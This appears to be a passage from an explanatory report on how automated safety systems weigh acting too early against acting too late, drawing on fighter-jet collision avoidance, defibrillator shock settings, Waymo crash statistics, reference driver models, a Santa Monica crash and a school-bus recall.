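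The ranking is workable because the software can wait until very late. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes the recovery as starting when impact is imminent. In a rough calculation, an upright aircraft diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. Pulling up at 5 g, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,000 m and loses another 135 m or so before it is level. Over flat ground, the software could therefore leave the pull-up until about 1.4 s before impact, plus a margin for error and any time it needs to roll the aircraft upright. By then, a pilot who knew what he was doing would almost certainly have pulled up already, so respecting the pilot's control rarely conflicts with saving him.

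The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved by the system since September 2014. The count assumes that the pilots would otherwise have crashed, which is fairly safe to assume because the system intervenes so late. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had only begun fitting the system. The F-35 began receiving it in 2019.

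### When to shock a heart

An implanted defibrillator has even fewer choices. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the device begins treatment when the heart rate stays above a set limit for a set time. Many devices also check whether the fast rhythm starts in the heart's upper chambers, where it is usually less dangerous. The device may try a burst of rapid pacing first, and it gives a shock if that fails.

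Doctors once set implanted defibrillators with low heart-rate limits and short waits before a shock because they thought any delay could be fatal, and many patients received needless shocks as a result. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis in which patients who received needless shocks had twice the risk of death, possibly because a shock can weaken the heart muscle. Sicker patients may also have received more of these shocks, so this kind of comparison cannot show how much harm the shocks did.

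Arthur Moss and colleagues tested the settings in a trial called MADIT-RIT (2012). They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who had not yet had a cardiac arrest or a dangerous rhythm to one of three groups. Most of the details come from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012).

| Group | Patients | When treatment began |
|---|---|---|
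| Conventional | 514 | After 2.5 s at 170 to 199 beats per minute, or 1 s at 200 or more |
| Higher threshold | 500 | After 2.5 s at 200 or more |
| Longer wait | 486 | After 60 s at 170 to 199, 12 s at 200 to 249, and sooner above that |

Patients with the higher threshold received a first needless treatment at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.21) and died at less than half its rate (0.45). The longer wait also greatly reduced needless treatment. Its hazard ratio for death was 0.56, but BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.02, so the reduction in deaths could be due to chance. Fainting, the most obvious danger of treating too late, was no more common in either group than in the conventional group.

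The new settings also reduced treatment of rhythms that doctors had considered dangerous. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower ones stop by themselves. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* therefore points out that a shock that restores a normal rhythm does not prove that the patient would have died without it. Designers who counted every successful shock as a life saved would have set the weights wrongly, even though the device's records would have seemed to support them.

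It is less clear why fewer patients died. The College called the results hypothesis-generating and suggested that rapid pacing, as well as shocks, might do harm. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial, but other trials also support longer waits. In ADVANCE III, the device waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24. At 200 beats per minute, the wait is at least 9 s instead of 5.4 s. Patients received fewer needless shocks and did not faint more often.

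Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial on MADIT-RIT in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. This is an openly stated ethical weight. Some patients may be worse off because treatment came late or not at all, but more benefit from avoiding needless treatment.

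Guidelines changed in the same direction. For patients without a previous dangerous rhythm, an international consensus statement from 2015 recommends treating only heart rates above a limit of 185 to 200 beats per minute, and only after they have lasted 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats. The European Society of Cardiology's 2022 guidelines give similar figures. But existing devices do not update automatically when guidelines change. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that far more patients have older devices than receive new ones each year, and doctors originally programmed many of the older devices before the trials.

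### How far this carries over to a street

A car faces a similar choice between acting needlessly and acting too late when the object ahead could be a person or a plastic bag. Designers can decide beforehand how likely it must be that the object is a person before the car brakes. They could store this threshold for each combination of speed, distance, closing speed and gap to the vehicle behind. With the probability that the object is a person, that makes five variables, as many as in the ACAS X table.

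Settings from one machine do not transfer to another, so the length of the wait has to come from evidence about the particular hazard. Defibrillator patients benefited from a longer wait because many fast rhythms stop without treatment. Uber also had its car in Tempe wait one second for certainty, but the danger to a pedestrian in front of a car seldom passes unless the car acts.

Choosing between a pedestrian and a cyclist is harder to prepare for. If each variable can take 25 values, five variables give 25⁵, or about 10 million situations. Describing a street with three other people takes 13 variables: a position and a velocity in two dimensions for each person, plus the car's own speed. That gives 25¹³, or about 1.5 billion billion situations. *Policy Compression* describes ways to shrink the aviation tables, for example by splitting them into smaller ones, but splitting works less well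 when people react to one another. Designers can still fix the weights in advance and leave the car to calculate the rest, as the Munich planner does, but the car then needs good predictions in the last second.

The larger difference is who bears the consequences. A needless shock and a missed one both harm the defibrillator patient, so his doctor is weighing two dangers to the same person, who can ask for different settings. A fighter pilot is in much the same position, and in a mid-air collision the people in both aircraft usually die. The designers of these machines could concentrate on how much harm to expect because they rarely had to decide whose harm counted more. A car that swerves to save a pedestrian can endanger a cyclist in the next lane, who gains nothing from the swerve and has not agreed to any setting.

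Data on outcomes are also harder to get for cars. The ACAS X designers could replay more than 100,000 real encounters, and Moss and colleagues could compare death rates among 1,500 patients because people with serious heart disease die fairly often. Suppose a company randomly gave its cars one of two emergency settings, and the death rate was the American average of one per 80 million miles with one setting and half that with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need nearly 4 billion miles of driving with each setting, enough for about 47 deaths under the worse one. It could learn sooner from minor injuries and hard stops because they are much more common. Those data would help it choose when to brake, but however much it collected, it could not learn from them how much of the cyclist's safety it may give up to protect the pedestrian.

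## How to test a decision that has no agreed right answer

When a car has to endanger either a pedestrian or a cyclist, testers have no agreed answer to check its choice against. Regulators still have to decide whether to let the car on the road. One way to judge the car is to compare it with another driver in the same situation.

In the 15 m example, a car that brakes after 0.3 s hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h, while a person who brakes after 0.8 s hits her at 41 km/h. The cyclist in the next lane is safe in both cases. The car does better for the pedestrian without putting anyone else at more risk, so it did better whatever ethical weights the tester prefers. If the car instead swerves, sparing the pedestrian but endangering the cyclist, the tester cannot say which driver did better without deciding how much each person's risk counts. Comparisons like this detect avoidable harm well but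 are poor at judging harm that a driver moved from one person to another.

### A simulated driver who never looks away

Testers compare a machine with a reference driver model, which simulates an attentive human driver. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), simulates a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. According to *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, no human driver is this consistent, so the model sets a higher standard than the average motorist does.

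It is hard to decide when the simulated driver should react. In a laboratory, the experimenter starts a clock when a light comes on. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that traffic often has no such moment. A pedestrian may glance at the road, lean forward and then step off the kerb, and a tester who starts the clock at the glance will find every driver slow. The paper proposes starting the clock when events first become surprising, meaning that they depart from what a driver would have expected.

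One measure of surprise compares what happened with what seemed most likely:

surprise = log₂(p_max / p)

Here p is the probability the driver gave to what happened, and p_max is the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely. Suppose she thought there was an 80% chance that an oncoming van would stay in its lane and a 5% chance that it would cross the line. The surprise is 0 if the van stays and log₂(0.80 / 0.05) = 4 if it crosses.

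The surprise adds up, and the driver responds when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8 and new evidence arrives every 0.1 s. A van that cuts across sharply might add 4 each time, so she responds after 0.2 s. A van that drifts across might add only 1, so she responds after 0.8 s. The model's reaction time therefore varies, which fits the finding that people respond sooner to hazards that develop quickly.

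Testers then run a counterfactual simulation, which replays a real event with a different driver. NIEON, the simulated human, starts with the speed and position the automated car had when the conflict began, even if that speed was too fast for the street. The simulation therefore tests only collision avoidance.

### A simulated driver who chooses what to do

NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), based on research with Delft University of Technology. ReD also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and it revises that choice as the situation changes. Waymo says the model can also represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids the conflict altogether.

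*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how the underlying model works. The simulated driver perceives how large another vehicle looks and how fast its apparent size is growing, but not its exact distance, and cannot detect growth below a certain rate. In one simulation, the driver took 0.6 s to perceive that the car ahead was braking.

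The simulated driver then generates many paths the other vehicle might take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Once the other driver breaks a rule, the simulation stops assuming that he will obey it. Surprise builds up as before, and when it reaches the threshold, the simulated driver drops its plan and considers new ones. To reflect human limits, the researchers restrict how many plans it can compare and add a 0.2 s delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

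The model driver picks the plan with the lowest expected penalty, which depends on the weights given to keeping speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, keeping a safe margin, and avoiding collisions or making them less severe. The model measures severity by relative speed at impact, so hitting a pedestrian at a relative speed of 30 km/h counts as no worse than hitting the back of a lorry at the same relative speed. This caused no problem in the published tests, where the only other road user was a vehicle. But using the same measure to judge a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist would assume in advance that the two are equally bad at the same relative speed.

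Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing the line. They then tested it, unchanged, on a third, in which a car turned into the driver's path without giving way. The model closely reproduced the behaviour of people in a driving simulator, which is good evidence that it captures more than the cases it was fitted to. None of the three situations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the other vehicle never responded to the driver.

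Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", which is close to the wording of the new UN regulations and of British law. Neither defines such a driver precisely, so a model that does could become influential, and Waymo is working with regulators and standards bodies on how to use ReD. But the simulator data show how volunteers drove, which is not necessarily how a careful driver should drive. Four of the seven researchers behind the model work at Waymo, which has an interest in how the standard is set. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least check how the model behaves.

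### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Waymo researchers simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake, first with Waymo's system and then with a model driver called NIEON. Waymo's system entered a conflict in 16 of the simulations.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
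| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

NIEON, a model of an ideally attentive human driver, made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. Waymo's system left 7% of the original injury risk, less than half the 16% that NIEON left. According to *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo's system did better on injury risk in every event, which presumably includes ties where both drivers avoided the collision.

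Waymo's system prevented only two more collisions than NIEON. With only 16 conflicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93% for Waymo's system and from about 35% to 85% for NIEON, so a different set of crashes could easily have reversed the order. The consistent advantage on injury risk is better evidence. All the crashes come from one suburban area, and Waymo tested its own product: it built the model, ran the simulations and wrote the paper.

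The figures also leave out one of the system's advantages, its ability to stay out of conflicts. Waymo reports elsewhere that its system avoided 82% of collisions in this role in its Chandler reconstructions, and all of them when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash. The 82% presumably includes crashes where the system never entered a conflict. The comparison with NIEON starts from conflicts the car had already entered, so it does not measure how well the car avoids them.

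The study is a limited test of ethical quality because it measures how much avoidable harm the system prevents, but not how the system divides harm it cannot avoid. Its score is the percentage reduction in everyone's combined injury risk, which builds in the rule of minimising expected harm. A car that swerved into a cyclist would therefore score well whenever the swerve lowered the total risk.

### Crashes per million miles

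Crash statistics avoid the problem of modelling a human driver, and they cover conflict avoidance as well as collision avoidance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published rates imply the counts below. The intervals come from a standard calculation on the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human figure as exact.

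| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| An injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

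The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human crash rates. Waymo calculates these rates from police records of crashes off motorways in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure has no such correction.

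Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare separately. At the rate in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in three over the same distance, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is the best independent check available, although two of them had earlier helped write a research checklist with Waymo staff. During the period they studied, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. They therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After excluding events such as running over debris, they judged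 that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22% of the remaining 736.

Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60 to 75%), and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Two teams using different methods found a large reduction. The judgements about police reports are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against the cars, which makes their estimate cautious.

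The two estimates of the human crash rate differ much more than the conclusions drawn from them. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the independent study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the independent study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo's benchmark reflects the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was 76% lower than the human rate in the independent study, based on only five crashes, and 90% lower than Waymo's own benchmark.

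Other criticisms concern what the comparison means. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues argue that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

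### Who gets the benefit

A lower injury total can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In an invented example, human drivers injure 300 people in cars and 20 cyclists over some distance, while automated cars injure 60 people in cars and 30 cyclists over the same distance. The total falls by 72%, from 320 to 90, but injuries to cyclists rise by 50%.

Waymo's figures show no such shift among the broad groups it counts. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with the roughly 20% expected if humans had been driving. This is fairly strong evidence against the fear that these cars protect their passengers by putting people outside at greater risk.

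The independent study could not have detected a shift on this scale. It found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so cyclists might have been much safer around Waymo's cars or in several times as much danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in crashes with cyclists, a study needs a fleet to drive the distance over which human drivers would have about 36 of them. That is about 150 million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate for injuries to cyclists, or about 700 million at the independent study's rate for police-reported crashes with cyclists.

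Airbag data show a difference hidden in the injury totals, which is that Waymo's cars benefit people in other vehicles but benefit their own occupants more. Waymo's own airbags go off 95% less often than those of a human-driven car. Crashes that set off an airbag only in another vehicle occur about 0.24 times per million miles, against 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of about 56%. The gap is probably due to which car hits the other. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars seldom ran into the vehicle in front. When one car runs into another that has stopped, the front airbags that go off are usually in the striking car.

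Detecting finer shifts in risk would require better data. The federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash, so researchers cannot tell how many people were hurt or, in many cases, who was hurt. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to use the same injury scale as the police and to require every company to publish its mileage by month and place. To learn whether children or the residents of a particular district bear more of the risk, researchers would also need each injured person's age and role, and some measure of how often such people encounter the cars.

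Even with complete crash records, a company would detect a shift in risk only after people had been hurt. It could find one sooner by logging how much room its cars leave each cyclist, how fast they pass, and how often cyclists have to brake or swerve. A fleet can collect millions of these measurements in the time it takes to have one serious crash. If the planner also stored the risks it had estimated for the trajectories it rejected, an auditor could see whose safety it had given up and for what. These records would show what weights the car was using, but people would still have to decide whether to accept those weights.

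### The Santa Monica crash, replayed

Statistics are of little use for collisions involving children, so investigators have to judge each case individually. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near her school in Santa Monica in January 2026, it was only the second time one of the company's automated cars had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited by KQED.

The preliminary NTSB report gives the car's speed before braking, 17 mph, but no speed at impact and no cause. The two impact speeds, under 6 mph for the car and about 14 mph for an attentive human driver, come only from Waymo. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo describing its model as peer-reviewed. Waymo made the claim five days after the crash, so reviewers could only have assessed the method, not the speeds and distances Waymo entered for this case.

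Waymo's claim is plausible because it requires its car to have started braking only about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have. At the braking rate used earlier, 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 m. A car at 17 mph covers the extra 2 m in just over a quarter of a second.

The same calculation can show how much the earlier speed mattered. If the car took 0.55 s to respond, close to the earlier estimate for a production system, the girl appeared about 7.3 m ahead and the human in Waymo's comparison took about 0.8 s to respond.

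| Speed when the girl appeared | Impact speed, Waymo's car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | none, the car stops | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | none, the car stops | none, the car stops |

On these assumptions, a careful person driving at 13 mph would have done better than the machine at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly. The machine would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit in the school zone it had left about 40 feet earlier. The girl was running from the car's left, and the car hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A slower car might have missed her even without stopping.

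Waymo can fairly answer that 17 mph was well under the posted 25 mph, and that many people probably drive past the school at least as fast. Measuring speeds on that street at drop-off time would test the second claim, but it would only show what drivers normally do, and NHTSA is asking what they ought to do. The agency expects to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools at those hours, including whether it keeps to posted limits (NHTSA, 2026).

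A fairer replay would begin earlier, at the stop sign in front of the school, where the car dropped off a passenger and then turned left. The simulated driver would see the double-parked cars and the crossing guard, and would choose her own speed before any child appeared. ReD could in principle be used for this, since Waymo says it can model how a competent driver anticipates risks. Researchers would first have to show that it predicts how people drive past places where a child might be hidden, which the published tests on three conflicts between cars do not cover. The result would also depend on how strongly they made the simulated driver prefer keeping her speed, so in setting that preference they would be deciding how much delay a child's safety is worth.

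### Checking a repair

The right action at a stopped school bus is settled. When the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other vehicles must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars have still had trouble with this rule, and it has been hard to tell whether the company has fixed the fault.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Nobody had changed the feature itself, but the new prediction method changed which of two rules the car followed, and therefore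 whether the convenience of the bus took priority over the safety of the children getting on or off.

Waymo tested a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

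A repair can pass its tests and still not solve the problem, as an incident on 12 January 2026 suggests. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If engineers had replayed the 2025 incidents with the corrected software, the car might have handled every one correctly, because this failure had a different cause. To verify the repair, they would have to test the whole task of staying stopped for a school bus, including the remote assistant's part in it.

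Five human drivers passed the same bus, so comparing the car with them would make its behaviour look normal, even though it broke a rule that protects children. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Such figures help estimate how much danger the fault added, but they don't excuse a machine that is supposed to obey the rule every time.

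Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Later changes may have worked, but schools also close for the summer, and the first violation known to Waymo in 2025 did not lead to a citation. The strength of the evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars have met. If they had met 1,000 without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles that fail to stop. Footage like this could be used to measure violations by both Waymo cars and human drivers without relying on the company, provided that somebody also counts the vehicles that stopped.
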